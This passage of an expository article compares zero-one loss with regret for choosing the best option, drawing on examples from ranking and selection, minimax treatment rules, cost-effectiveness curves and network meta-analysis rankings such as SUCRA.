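| B | 0 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Under zero-one loss, the farmer picks B, the option with the lowest posterior mean. If the shop stops selling C, A's probability of being best rises to 0.58 and the zero-one pick switches to A, although the farmer has learned nothing new about A or B. The posterior means of A and B stay at 0.2 and 0, so under regret loss the farmer picks A or C (they tie) before the change and A afterwards.

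More copies make the effect larger. If nine nearly identical brands are each worth about 1.2, B is best with probability 0.115 and each copy with probability 0.098. Zero-one loss still picks B, which has an expected regret of 1.26, compared with 0.06 for any of the nine.

The pick under zero-one loss also depends on whether the copies, A and C, are exactly tied. If they are, choosing either one counts as correct whenever B is worse, so each has a 0.58 chance of being correct and zero-one loss no longer picks B. A difference between A and C too small to measure is enough to switch the pick back to B. The jump in zero-one loss at a tie therefore affects the pick as well as the score a rule receives.

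### How much normal posteriors disagree

The option with the largest posterior mean and the option most likely to be best can differ in less extreme cases too. In *Dynamic Sampling Allocation and Design Selection*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2016) find that picking the largest sample mean is not necessarily optimal when the goal is correct selection averaged over a prior. Their *Online Supplement to 'Dynamic Sampling Allocation and Design Selection'* proves that, with independent normal posteriors, the two picks are the same if there are only two options or if all the posterior variances are equal. With three or more options and unequal variances, the data always have a positive probability of making the two picks differ.

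The reason is the same one that favoured B. When several options have the same posterior mean, the one with the widest posterior is the most likely to be best. It is also the most likely to be worst, but zero-one loss is the same for choosing the worst option as for choosing the second best. Because the probabilities change continuously with the posterior means, the option with the widest posterior is still the most likely to be best if its mean is slightly lower than the others.

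In simulations, the gain from allowing for this was small. The researchers compared picking the largest posterior mean with an approximation to the zero-one pick, for 10 and for 100 options, under five ways of dividing the observations. With 10 options and 250 observations spread equally, the approximation raised the probability of correct selection from 0.234 to 0.254. No other gain in their tables is much above two percentage points. The largest posterior mean has the lowest expected regret by construction, so these gains come with some increase in expected regret.

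The exact zero-one pick is also harder to compute, because it requires the integral above for every option. In the stochastic-control paper, Peng and colleagues aim for correct selection but select the largest posterior mean, because the two picks coincide in the limit. If every option keeps receiving observations and one is strictly best, each posterior narrows around the true value. The posterior probability that the truly best option is best then tends to 1, and its posterior mean becomes the highest. The prior also loses its influence, so picking the largest sample mean gives the same answer.

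### When the choice of loss does not matter

With equal sample sizes and equal variances, the losses can agree even when data are scarce. Bahadur's result on the largest sample mean concerned the shortfall $W$, which equals regret when the rule selects one population. Bahadur and Goodman extended the result in 1952, as did Erich Lehmann in 1966. *Minimax-Regret Treatment Rules with Many Treatments* (Masten, 2023) restates the theorem with its conditions. The samples must be independent and come from the same family of distributions, in which a higher observation is relatively more likely when the true value is higher. Relabelling the options must change only the labels, and the loss must never be larger for a better option than for a worse one.

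Under these conditions, the rule of picking the option with the largest sample mean has the lowest risk among all rules that treat the options impartially, whatever the true values are. Regret, zero-one loss and the loss for good selection within a tolerance all meet the condition on the loss. Zero-one loss meets it because any option that is worse than another already has the maximum loss of 1. The analyst can therefore pick the option with the largest sample mean without deciding which of these losses is right.

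The proof compares pairs of possibilities. Suppose A's sample mean is higher than B's, and consider two true values, one high and one low. Either A has the high value and B the low one, or the other way round. With $n$ normal observations per option and error variance $\sigma^2$, the first possibility makes the data more likely by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{n(\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B)(\theta_{\text{high}} - \theta_{\text{low}})}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

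If each sample mean has a standard error of 1, A's sample mean is one unit above B's, and their true values are also one unit apart, the data are about 2.7 times as likely when A is the better option as when B is. Picking A is right in the more likely case, so it has the lower average loss however large the penalty for a mistake. Every arrangement of true values can be paired with one in which A's and B's values are swapped, and summing over these pairs proves the theorem. The same argument applies to a Bayesian whose prior treats the options alike. With equal sample sizes, such a Bayesian picks the option with the largest sample mean under both zero-one loss and regret.

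Considering only impartial rules does not raise the lowest achievable worst-case risk. Shuffling the labels at random before applying any rule produces an impartial rule, whose risk is the average of the original rule's risks over all rearrangements of the true values. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the shuffled rule's worst-case risk is no higher than the original's. The largest-sample-mean rule does at least as well as the shuffled rule, so it is minimax among all rules for both regret and zero-one loss.

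A similar agreement holds for picking a fixed share of the options. Gu and Koenker show that, when all measurements are equally precise, the posterior probability of belonging to the top tenth rises with the measurement. The posterior mean also rises with the measurement, so both criteria select the same group. When precision varies, they can select different groups, partly because posterior means shrink noisy measurements further towards the average.

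Unequal sample sizes break the theorem's symmetry. Suppose three options are almost tied, with one slightly better than the others. With equal samples, the best option has the highest sample mean about a third of the time. If the analyst then collects a very large sample on the best option alone, its sample mean settles near its true value. It is then highest only when both other sample means fall below that value, which happens about a quarter of the time. Masten mentions that under the largest-sample-mean rule, the probability of correct selection can fall as the sample on the best option grows.

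### Two treatments without a prior

Without a prior, the analyst can minimise the worst-case risk instead. Minimising worst-case regret often leads to simple rules, whether or not it is a good principle. *Asymptotics for Statistical Treatment Rules* (Hirano and Porter, 2006) derives rules for choosing between two treatments under regret and under a two-point loss. The two-point loss is $K_0$ for withholding a new treatment that is better and $K_1$ for adopting one that is not, regardless of the size of the difference. When $K_0 = K_1 = 1$, this is zero-one loss, except that adopting the new treatment counts as an error when the two are exactly equal.

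Exact results are hard to get for realistic data, such as survey records on people in job-training programmes, so the analysis uses a large-sample approximation. If the difference between the treatments stayed fixed as the sample size $n$ grew, every sensible rule would eventually pick the better treatment, and the approximation could not distinguish between the rules. The difference is therefore assumed to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps the choice equally hard at every sample size. In the limit, the analyst sees a single draw from a normal distribution and must decide whether a combination of its unknown means is positive. By a 1956 theorem of Karlin and Rubin, the analyst then needs to consider only cutoff rules, which adopt the new treatment if its estimated gain exceeds some number $c$ of standard errors.

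Each loss leads to its own cutoff. Measure the true gain in standard errors and write $z$ for its size. If the new treatment is better, a cutoff rule has expected regret $z\,\Phi(c - z)$, and if it is worse, $z\,\Phi(-c - z)$. Raising $c$ increases the first and reduces the second. The larger of the two worst cases is as small as possible when they are equal, which happens at $c = 0$. Under two-point loss, the worst cases lie just on either side of no difference, where the expected losses are $K_0\Phi(c)$ and $K_1(1 - \Phi(c))$. These are equal when

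$$\Phi(c) = \frac{K_1}{K_0 + K_1},$$

which also gives $c = 0$ if the two penalties are the same. So for regret and for symmetric two-point loss, Hirano and Porter arrive at one rule: adopt the new treatment if its estimated gain is positive, using an efficient estimator such as maximum likelihood.

They note that this rule is less conservative than a hypothesis test at a conventional significance level. A one-sided test at the 5% level has $c = 1.645$, which is the minimax cutoff for someone who thinks wrongly adopting a treatment is 19 times as bad as wrongly withholding one. The test's worst-case expected regret is about 0.84 standard errors, compared with 0.17 for the rule with a cutoff of zero.

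Although the two losses lead to the same rule here, zero-one loss gives a weaker reason for using it. No rule can guarantee an error probability below one half, and a coin toss has an error probability of exactly one half, so it is also minimax under zero-one loss. However, its expected regret is half the difference between the treatments, so it is unbounded if the difference can be arbitrarily large.

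### Small samples and many treatments

In a 2009 paper, Jörg Stoye found exact minimax-regret rules for choosing between two treatments with outcomes between 0 and 1, for any sample size. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, describe the method as a game against an imaginary opponent, "nature", who chooses the true distributions to make regret large. Nature chooses a moderate gap between the treatments because expected regret is largest there. A rule is minimax regret if it and a choice by nature are best replies to each other.

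The solution is first worked out for outcomes that are either 0 or 1. To extend it to outcomes between 0 and 1, the analyst turns an outcome of 0.7, for example, into a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise. This keeps the average outcome the same, so the guarantee still holds, but the rule then depends partly on chance even when the data clearly favour one treatment.

If each treatment has the same number of patients, Stoye's rule picks the one with more successes and breaks ties with a coin toss. Chen and Guggenberger (2025) prove in *A Note on Minimax Regret Rules with Multiple Treatments in Finite Samples* that its generalisation is minimax regret for any finite number of treatments. When a fair coin assigns each patient to one of two treatments, the groups can differ in size, and the rule picks the treatment with the higher value of successes minus failures. An untried treatment scores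 0, the same as one that worked for half its patients.

In an example from Manski, treatment 1 succeeds for 550 of 1,000 patients and treatment 2 for 99 of 100. The rule picks treatment 1, because its score is $550 - 450 = 100$ and treatment 2's is $99 - 1 = 98$. This looks odd, since treatment 2 has a success rate of 99% against 55%. Masten explains that the rule is optimal only for someone who commits to it before knowing how many patients each treatment will get. Assigning 1,100 patients by fair coin flips would almost never produce such an uneven split, and if the experimenter fixes the split in advance, the rule is no longer minimax regret.

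The largest-sample-mean rule isn't minimax regret for a fixed unequal split either. Masten compared several rules for two treatments with 0-or-1 outcomes. One alternative estimates each success rate with the minimax estimator for squared error, which pulls the observed rate towards one half, and more strongly in small samples:

$$\hat\theta_i = \frac{s_i + \sqrt{n_i}/2}{n_i + \sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $s_i$ is the number of successes among $n_i$ patients. The rule then picks the treatment with the larger estimate. These are the worst-case expected regrets for six patients.

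| Rule | Five patients and one | Three patients each |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sample mean | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| Successes minus failures | 0.209 | 0.071 |
| Largest squared-error minimax estimate | 0.108 | 0.071 |

With five patients on one treatment and one on the other, the first and third rules differ only when the sample means tie, which happens if all six patients succeed or all six fail. The first rule then picks at random. The third picks the treatment with five successes if all succeed, and the treatment with only one failure if all fail, which cuts the worst-case regret by a quarter. Here, estimates designed for squared error lead to better choices. Masten doesn't claim that the third rule is optimal, and computes the minimax-regret rules for some small samples numerically.

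Extra data can increase the worst-case expected regret of the largest-sample-mean rule. With one patient on each treatment, this regret is 0.125, but adding four patients to one treatment raises it to 0.143.

Masten finds that, for three treatments under random assignment, the obvious extension of the successes-minus-failures rule does not minimize maximum regret. A Bayesian rule with a standard prior does better with 4 or 6 patients in total and worse with 8 or 10. The differences are small, so an analyst would lose little by using either rule.

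All of these results measure a treatment by its average outcome. Guggenberger and colleagues study a decision maker who cares about a quantile of the outcomes instead, such as the median. They prove that when the sample contains both treatments, every rule is minimax regret, including rules that ignore the data, and the worst-case regret is always 1, the largest possible. This happens because a quantile can jump when the distribution of outcomes changes slightly. If one drug works for 50.1% of patients and another for 49%, their median outcomes are 1 and 0, though the drugs are nearly the same. A doctor who picks the better drug 90% of the time produces successes in just under half of patients, so the median outcome is 0 and the regret is 1. Regret is a useful guide to near ties only if the value it measures changes smoothly with the distribution of outcomes.

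### The most probable best

The most careful argument for picking the option most likely to be best comes from simulation studies. An engineer who simulates factory layouts has to estimate inputs, such as the rate at which orders arrive, from limited data. One layout may be best if orders arrive quickly and another if they arrive slowly, and running the simulation longer will not show which rate is right.

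Kim, Kim and Song (2022), in *Selection of the Most Probable Best*, assign a probability to each plausible set of inputs and simulate the options under each set to find the best one. For each option, they add up the probabilities of the input sets in which it is best. They pick the option with the highest total, which they call the most probable best. If the probabilities come from a posterior distribution, this is the Bayes rule under zero-one loss, which is 0 for picking the best option and 1 otherwise.

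In one example, a company chooses which product to launch when the state of the economy is uncertain. Three criteria lead to three different products.

| Criterion | Product chosen | Probability that it has the largest market share |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable best | 3 | 0.44 |
| Highest average market share | 7 | about 0.22 |
| Highest expected sales revenue | 4 | 0.14 |

Kim and colleagues argue that average market share is hard to interpret because the size of the market changes with the economy. Suppose a boom has probability 0.6 and brings 100,000 buyers, while a slump brings 20,000. Product X would take 30% of the market in a boom and 10% in a slump, and product Y would take 24% and 20%. Y has the higher average share, 22.4% against 22%, but X has the higher average sales, 18,800 units against 16,000. Regret therefore picks Y if the company counts shares and X if it counts units.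 X is more likely to be the best option on either measure, because it leads in a boom and changing the units doesn't change which product leads.

This is an advantage when nobody can say how a gain in one state of the world compares with a gain in another. It matters less to a company that cares about revenue, which is easy to average across booms and slumps. Such a company should launch Product 4, even though that product would probably not lead the market. Product 3 is the right choice if the goal is to lead the market, perhaps because retailers stock only the leading brand.

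Kim and colleagues also connect their method to regret. Some planners minimise the value at risk of regret, the level that regret does not exceed with a chosen probability, such as 95%. An option that is best with at least that probability has a value at risk of zero, so no other option can beat it on this criterion. In the fertiliser example, B is best with probability 0.6, so it is the better choice at the 60% level. At the 95% level, B's value at risk is 10 and A's is 1, so A is the better choice. Product 3 is guaranteed a value at risk of zero only at levels up to 44%, where a planner would be ignoring more than half of the possible outcomes.

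The engineer can also use the probabilities to judge the risk from uncertain inputs. Kim and colleagues consider the risk of a suboptimal choice low if one option is far more likely than the rest to be best, but if several are close, more input data may reduce the risk. The probabilities are harder to interpret when two layouts are almost identical, because the two will split the probability between them even though choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference.

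*Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection* (2025) covers the case where the engineer must divide a budget between buying input data and running simulations. It uses the most probable best as an estimate of which option is optimal. Zero-one loss suits this estimate better than it suits the final choice, because the estimate is a label and the data are bought to make that label converge to the right one. Kim and colleagues note that the idea was used earlier in medical studies that report the probability that each treatment is the most cost-effective.

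## Ranking medical treatments by the chance of being best

Medical researchers compute the probability that each treatment is best in two fields, health economics and network meta-analysis. Health economists apply it to net benefit, which puts health and cost on one scale in units of money. They usually measure health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. If a health service will pay $\lambda$ for a QALY, and treatment $i$ adds $e_i$ QALYs per patient at a cost of $c_i$, its net benefit is

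$$\theta_i = \lambda e_i - c_i .$$

At €20,000 per QALY, a drug that adds 0.5 QALYs and costs €2,000 has a net benefit of €8,000. Here a treatment's true value is its net benefit, and regret is the net benefit lost by choosing the wrong treatment.

### Three curves

Treatments' effects and costs aren't known exactly, so analysts build a model of the disease, draw its uncertain inputs at random many times, and calculate each treatment's net benefit in each draw. Wolff, Qendri and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty*, compared nine ways of graphing the results.

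The cost-effectiveness acceptability curve plots a treatment's probability of being best, which is the share of draws in which it has the highest net benefit, at each price $\lambda$ for a QALY. The acceptability frontier plots this probability only for the treatment with the highest *expected* net benefit at each price. The expected loss curve plots each treatment's posterior expected regret, which is how far its net benefit falls short of the best treatment's in the same draw, averaged over all draws. All three cover a range of prices because health services differ in what they will pay for a QALY.

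Suppose doctors face an outbreak and do not know which of two strains is causing it. Strain 1 has probability 0.6. Narrow drug 1 cures everyone with strain 1 and nobody with strain 2, narrow drug 2 does the reverse, and a broad drug cures 80% of patients with either strain. A cure adds 0.5 QALYs and each drug costs €2,000. At €20,000 per QALY, the amounts per patient in euros are as follows.

| Treatment | Net benefit, strain 1 | Net benefit, strain 2 | Expected net benefit | Probability of being best | Expected loss |
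|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow drug 1 | 8,000 | −2,000 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 4,000 |
| Narrow drug 2 | −2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 6,000 |
| Broad drug | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8,000 |

At every price above €5,000 per QALY, one of the narrow drugs always beats the broad drug, so the broad drug has no chance of being the best treatment and its acceptability curve stays at zero. It is still the sensible choice, and is on the frontier, because it has the highest expected net benefit and the lowest expected loss.

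If a laboratory could identify the strain, doctors would always use the right narrow drug and gain €8,000 per patient instead of €6,000. The €2,000 difference is the expected value of perfect information, the most it could be worth paying per patient to remove the uncertainty. It always equals the expected loss of the best available choice, which is the lowest point of the expected loss curve.

### Claxton's argument against significance tests

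Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should choose the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant. Many medical researchers would ask whether a new treatment is significantly better than the old one before recommending it.

The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* argues that a health service has to give its patients one of the available treatments, so it cannot suspend judgement as a scientist can. Keeping the old treatment after failing to reject the null hypothesis is still a choice, and it may lose a lot of net benefit. A euro of net benefit lost by wrongly keeping the old treatment is worth the same as a euro lost by wrongly adopting the new one. A significance test guards much more heavily against wrong adoption, which favours the old treatment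 only because that treatment came first.

Suppose a trial estimates that a new drug's net benefit is €500 per patient higher than the old drug's, with a standard error of €400. The one-sided p-value is 0.11, so requiring significance at the 5% level would mean keeping the old drug. With a normal posterior and a flat prior, the expected regret is about €520 per patient for keeping the old drug and €20 for switching. Over 1,000 patients, keeping the old drug therefore loses an expected €500,000 in net benefit compared with switching.

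Choosing a treatment by its acceptability curve can amount to running a significance test. According to the blog post, for two treatments and under some conditions on the design, the height of the curve is one minus the p-value. The new drug above has a 0.89 probability of being cost-effective, so a committee that requires at least 0.95 will reject it, as the test did.

Claxton's argument is weakest in assuming that the decision cannot wait. A health service can delay funding a new treatment until more evidence arrives. Its patients get the old treatment in the meantime, so waiting is also an option with a net benefit. It may be the best option if adopting the new treatment would be hard to undo or would stop the trials that could resolve the uncertainty. But an analyst can only tell whether waiting is best by comparing costs and benefits, which a p-value does not measure.

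### When the best buy is never the likeliest

The outbreak is an extreme case, with only two possible states of the world. Barton, Briggs and Fenwick (2008), in *Optimal Cost-Effectiveness Decisions*, showed that the same thing can happen when uncertainty follows a multivariate normal distribution. They built a template that replicated an earlier analysis of several options, then varied the options' variances and correlations.

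The option with the highest expected net benefit may never have the highest probability of being cost-effective. Conversely, an option can have the highest probability at some prices per unit of health even though extended dominance rules it out, meaning that some mixture of two other options would deliver more health for the same money. Such an option does not have the highest expected net benefit at any price.

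Correlation matters because it changes which treatment wins each draw without changing any treatment's average. If two versions of a drug share most of their uncertainty, they split the wins, as the near-identical fertiliser brands did. Barton and colleagues recommend using the frontier to show how uncertain the best choice is, and advise against using acceptability curves to make the choice.

The probability of being best is split more thinly as the number of options grows. Wolff and colleagues applied their nine methods to a model of 37 strategies for breast cancer prevention, 36 of which were mammography schedules with different intervals and screening periods. Over part of the price range, the strategy with the highest expected net benefit had less than a 20% probability of being cost-effective, but the expected loss curve shows that the second-best strategy there was at most €250 worse.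 The top strategy's probability is low because several schedules are nearly as good as each other. With 108 strategies for monitoring lung cancer patients, most acceptability curves are too crowded near zero to read, while the expected loss curves remain distinct.

Wolff and colleagues also relaxed the acceptability curve by counting a strategy as cost-effective in a draw if its net benefit was at least 99.95% of the highest. This turns the probability of correct selection into a probability of good selection. The tolerance is awkward because it is a percentage, so its value in euros depends on how much of the net benefit the analyst counts. If patients have 20 QALYs left at €50,000 each, 0.05% comes to about €500. If the analyst counts only the QALYs that screening adds, it may come to only €1. A tolerance in euros would avoid this problem.

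The choice of criterion makes no difference when one treatment is far ahead. In *Cost-effectiveness of linezolid to ventilator-associated pneumonia in Colombia*, the antibiotic linezolid has the highest expected net benefit, by \$1,048 per patient, and a 0.99 probability of being the most cost-effective treatment. The expected value of perfect information is only \$2.22 per patient.

### Thinly studied treatments at the top of the table

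Network meta-analysis combines trials that tested different sets of treatments. If some trials compared drug A with drug C and others compared B with C, the difference between their results gives an indirect estimate of A against B. This works if the trials are similar enough that each drug's advantage over C would be about the same in the other trials. Researchers can link such comparisons to estimate the effects of all the treatments and rank them.

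*Multivariate and network meta-analysis of multiple outcomes and multiple treatments* (Riley, Jackson and colleagues, 2017) compares eight clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack, using death within 30 to 35 days as the outcome. The 28 trials directly compared only 13 of the 28 possible pairs of drugs. To estimate each drug's chance of being best, the researchers took thousands of random draws from the estimated distribution of the effects and counted how often each drug came first.

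| Drug | Probability of being best | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| G (urokinase) | 51.7% | 3.0 |
| E (tenecteplase) | 21.5% | 2.6 |
| B (accelerated alteplase) | 18.3% | 2.3 |

G has clearly the highest probability of being best, but its estimated effect is similar to those of B and E, and Riley and colleagues consider the difference unlikely to matter to patients. G's estimate has a wide confidence interval, so G often comes out far ahead of the other drugs and sometimes far behind. It has a 14.4% chance of being the least effective of the eight, while the chance for B and E is close to zero.

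They then add an imaginary drug called Brexitocin, which nobody has tested. With no evidence, its effect could be almost anything, so it has about a 50% chance of being the best drug and a 50% chance of being the worst. A doctor who chose drugs by their probability of being best would have good reason to prescribe it. Chaimani, Higgins and colleagues (2013), in *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA*, also warn against ranking on this probability alone, because it can spuriously favour treatments with little evidence.

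Minimising expected regret does not fully solve this problem. If G and B have about the same average effect, they have about the same expected regret, which gives little reason to prefer either. The posterior mean can also overstate the effect of a treatment with little trial data. With a flat prior, it equals the estimate from the trials, and small trials are more likely than large ones to give an estimate that is much too high by chance. A prior that pulls weakly supported estimates towards the average would correct for this. Minimising expected regret does, however, rule out preferring G *because* its effect is uncertain.

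### SUCRA

Many researchers now rank treatments by SUCRA, the surface under the cumulative ranking curve, which uses the probabilities of all the ranks instead of only the top one. For $k$ treatments,

$$\text{SUCRA}_i = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{r=1}^{k-1} P(\text{rank}_i \le r) = \frac{k - \mathbb{E}[\text{rank}_i]}{k-1} .$$

A treatment's SUCRA (surface under the cumulative ranking curve) is 1 if it is certain to be best and 0 if it is certain to be worst. It also equals the treatment's probability of beating a rival, averaged over all rivals. Picking the treatment with the highest SUCRA is therefore the Bayes rule for a loss that counts how many treatments are better than the one picked.

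This loss penalizes picking the worst drug more than picking the second best, so a drug gains much less from having an uncertain effect. The mean ranks above correspond to SUCRA values of about 81% for B, 77% for E and 71% for G, which puts G third. Brexitocin, whose average rank is in the middle of the table, would score 50%.

Even a SUCRA of 50% is too high for an untested drug such as Brexitocin. Drugs B, E and G have good mean ranks, so the other five have an average rank of about 5.6 out of eight. Adding Brexitocin lowers each of them by another half a place on average, so at least one has a SUCRA of about 36% or less. SUCRA would therefore rank the untested drug above at least one tested drug. When the posteriors are independent and normal, uncertainty moves a treatment's chance of beating each rival towards one half, which lowers the SUCRA of treatments that look good and raises it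 for those that look bad.

SUCRA also ignores the size of the differences. With two options, it equals the probability of being best, so the risky fertiliser B from the earlier example, worth 11 or 0, scores 0.6 and A, worth 10, scores 0.4. Adding a third fertiliser that is certain to be worth 5, and so is always worse than A, raises A's score to 0.7 and leaves B's at 0.6, which reverses their order.

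Mbuagbaw, Rochwerg and colleagues (2017) give an example from sepsis treatment in *Approaches to interpreting and choosing the best treatments in network meta-analyses*. Among six types of intravenous fluid, balanced crystalloid had a SUCRA of 84.1% for reducing deaths and albumin had 74.5%. No trial had compared the two directly. The estimated ratio between their effects on mortality was 0.95, where 1 means no difference, with a credible interval from 0.65 to 1.38. Reviewers of the original analysis insisted on leaving out the rankings because they thought readers were very likely to misread them.

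SUCRA also cannot correct for biased trials. Chaimani and colleagues ranked six rheumatoid arthritis drugs by SUCRA, and rituximab came first with 83.4%, followed by etanercept with 75.9%. Small trials in this network tended to report larger benefits than large ones, and a model that adjusted for this ranked etanercept above rituximab.

Still, SUCRA does much better in practice than the probability of being best. Ades, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis*, reanalysed ten networks behind guidelines from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on treatments. For each network, they compared the treatments that a rule based on expected value would recommend with the same number of treatments from the top of each of the other rankings. The treatments matched in all ten networks for SUCRA and in six for the probability of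 being best.

### Penalising uncertainty

Guideline committees often recommend several treatments and prefer those with solid evidence. Neither practice follows from minimising expected regret, which requires choosing only one treatment and ignores uncertainty once each treatment's average is known. Ades and colleagues propose a rule called loss-adjusted expected value for risk-averse committees.

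A treatment has to pass two tests. Let $D$ be its advantage over a reference treatment, such as placebo or standard care. The committee calculates the expected loss from choosing the treatment when the reference is better, which is the expected regret of a choice between the two, and subtracts it from the average advantage:

$$\mathbb{E}[D] - \mathbb{E}[\max(-D, 0)] \ge 0 .$$

The treatment must also be close to the best one. Let $\Delta$ be its shortfall from the best treatment and $T$ the smallest difference that matters clinically. The rule adds the expected loss from shortfalls larger than $T$ to the average shortfall, and the total must not exceed $T$:

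$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] + \mathbb{E}[\max(\Delta - T, 0)] \le T .$$

The average advantage is already the expected gain minus the expected loss, so subtracting the loss again counts it twice. A treatment therefore beats the reference only if its expected gain is at least double its expected loss, whereas a rule based on regret would require only that the gain be larger than the loss. Decision theory gives no particular reason to use a factor of two, and a more cautious committee could use three.

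The penalty is mild. Ades and colleagues calculate that, for a normally distributed advantage with a mean of 1, the penalty halves the value when the standard deviation reaches 2.3 and cancels it at 3.6. With a standard deviation of 3.6, the treatment still has about a 61% chance of being better than the reference. A rule based on regret would accept any chance above 50%, while a conventional significance test would require 97.5%.

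In the ten NICE networks, the rule based on expected value recommended a median of five treatments and the loss-adjusted rule a median of three. The loss-adjusted rule dropped at most three treatments in any network. For 13 classes of smoking-cessation aids, the adjustment barely changed the comparison with placebo because, although the estimates were uncertain, nearly all were so far above zero that there was hardly any chance of choosing wrongly.

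Ades and colleagues contrast this with the rules of the GRADE working group, which develops methods for rating medical evidence. The procedure first admits treatments that beat the reference by a set margin with high probability, usually 97.5%, which favours precise estimates over large ones. It then discards any treatment that another beats by the same standard, which favours imprecise estimates, because it is hard to show that a treatment with an uncertain effect is worse. In three of the ten networks, GRADE left out the treatment with the highest expected value.

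To compare ranking methods, Ades and colleagues set up 25 hypothetical treatments, combining five means with five standard deviations. They call a ranking valid if it favours the higher mean when the uncertainty is the same, and the lower uncertainty when the mean is the same. SUCRA and the probability of being best both fail this test, while loss-adjusted expected value passes. Ordinary expected value also fails, but only because it ranks treatments with the same mean equally. The test therefore assumes risk aversion and cannot show that a committee should be risk-averse.

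A national health service arguably should not be risk-averse, because it makes so many decisions that good and bad luck roughly cancel out. Ades and colleagues accept this, and think risk aversion makes more sense for a patient who chooses once. They add that people in very poor health may prefer to gamble, so a risk-averse rule may not suit life-threatening conditions.

Squaring the regret is another way to penalise large mistakes. *Network Meta Analysis of Mean Survival* (Apsemidis, Mavridis and Demiris, 2025) includes this loss alongside zero-one loss, regret and the loss-adjusted rule when choosing cancer treatments by average survival. Suppose drug X adds 10 months for certain, while drug Y adds 15 months with probability 0.7 and nothing with probability 0.3. Minimising expected regret means choosing Y (3 months, against 3.5 for X), but minimising expected squared regret means choosing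 X (17.5, against 30 for Y).

The loss-adjusted rule also rejects Y if X is the reference treatment, because the expected gain of 3.5 months is less than twice the expected loss of 3 months. If Y is the reference, the rule rejects X. The rule therefore keeps whichever drug was in use first, which is the advantage Claxton wanted to remove. Squared regret picks X regardless of which drug the hospital used before.

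### The case for the probabilities

Some researchers defend the rankings by saying that each correctly answers a different question. Ranking by the probability of being best identifies the treatment most likely to come first, and ranking by SUCRA identifies the one that beats the largest share of its rivals on average. Ades and colleagues reply that anyone could invent any number of rankings this way, and that what matters is which question a decision maker should be trying to answer.

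The defence is stronger for acceptability curves because their users largely agree that the curves are not for choosing a treatment. *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* explains that researchers introduced them as an alternative to confidence intervals, which nobody uses to pick a treatment either. Barton and colleagues also see the curves as a way to represent uncertainty.

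People mix up the two uses. The frontier switches to another treatment when that treatment's expected net benefit becomes the highest, even though it may not be the most likely to be best, as the outbreak example showed. *Cost-utility analysis of antihypertensive medications in Nigeria* instead describes the frontier as showing when one treatment replaces another as the most likely to be optimal.

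Even as a description of uncertainty, the probability that a treatment is best leaves out how much would be lost by choosing wrongly. Barton and colleagues found that the expected value of perfect information can rise when the probability of a wrong decision falls. Suppose a new treatment costs €2,000 more than the old one. It adds 0.3 QALYs with probability 0.5, adds 0.15 with probability 0.3, and takes away 0.1 with probability 0.2.

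| Price per QALY | Best choice | Probability that it is wrong | Expected value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | Old treatment | 0.5 | €500 |
| €20,000 | New treatment | 0.2 | €800 |

At the higher price, the health service is much more likely to be right, but each mistake costs €4,000 instead of €1,000. Further research has become more valuable, but the health service would conclude the opposite if it looked only at the probability of error.

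Wolff and colleagues therefore propose a heat map that plots the expected loss and uses colour for the probability of being best. A planner who sees that two screening schedules differ by only a few euros can choose the one that is easier to run, even if the other has the higher expected net benefit.

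## Squared error: accurate estimates versus good choices

All the medical rankings above start from estimates of how well each treatment works, and analysts usually judge such estimates by squared error. If someone picks the option with the largest estimate, low squared error guarantees low regret, but regret can also be low when squared error is high, because very inaccurate estimates can still put the best option first.

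### Accurate estimates limit regret

Call the truly best option $b$ and the option with the largest estimate $p$. The regret of picking $p$ splits into three parts:

$$\theta_b - \theta_p = (\theta_b - \hat\theta_b) + (\hat\theta_b - \hat\theta_p) + (\hat\theta_p - \theta_p).$$

The middle part is zero or negative, because no estimate is larger than $\hat\theta_p$. Dropping it gives

$$\theta_b - \theta_p \le |\hat\theta_b - \theta_b| + |\hat\theta_p - \theta_p| .$$

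Regret is therefore at most the sum of two absolute errors, one for the best option and one for the option picked. The sum of two numbers is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the sum of their squares, so regret is also at most $\sqrt{2 L_{\text{sq}}}$, where $L_{\text{sq}}$ is the total squared error. A total squared error of 0.005 limits regret to 0.1. Regret can reach this limit. If the true values are 1.00 and 0.90 and both estimates are 0.95, the total squared error is 0.005, and an analyst who breaks the tie by picking the worse option has a regret of 0.1.

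The limit also holds on average. Expected regret is at most the square root of twice the expected squared error, so cutting the expected squared error by a factor of four halves the limit. *A Ranking Approach to Genomic Selection*, which is about using DNA to choose which plants or animals to breed, cites a similar result for a measure of how good a whole ranking is.

### Inaccurate estimates can still choose well

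The converse fails, as the near tie between fertilisers A and B showed earlier. With true values of 1.00 and 0.90, estimates of 1.50 and 0.40 lead to the right option, while 0.94 and 0.96 lead to the wrong one with about one seventieth of the squared error. To see why, write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the errors in the two estimates. Their squares add up to

$$e_1^2 + e_2^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + e_2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 - e_2)^2 .$$

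The first term is the error that the two estimates share. It shifts both by the same amount, so it cannot affect the pick. The second term comes from the difference between the errors, which causes a wrong pick only if it favours the worse option by more than the gap. With estimates of 1.50 and 0.40, the difference is large but favours the better option. With 0.94 and 0.96, the difference is only 0.12, but it favours the worse option and exceeds the gap of 0.1.

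With many options, an analyst should also check whether a reported squared error is a total or an average, because a small average can include a large error on one option. An average of 0.01 over 100 options is a total of 1, which could all come from overestimating one mediocre option by 1. The analyst might then pick that option and incur a regret of almost 1. Underestimating a bad option by 1 would produce the same squared error but not affect the choice.

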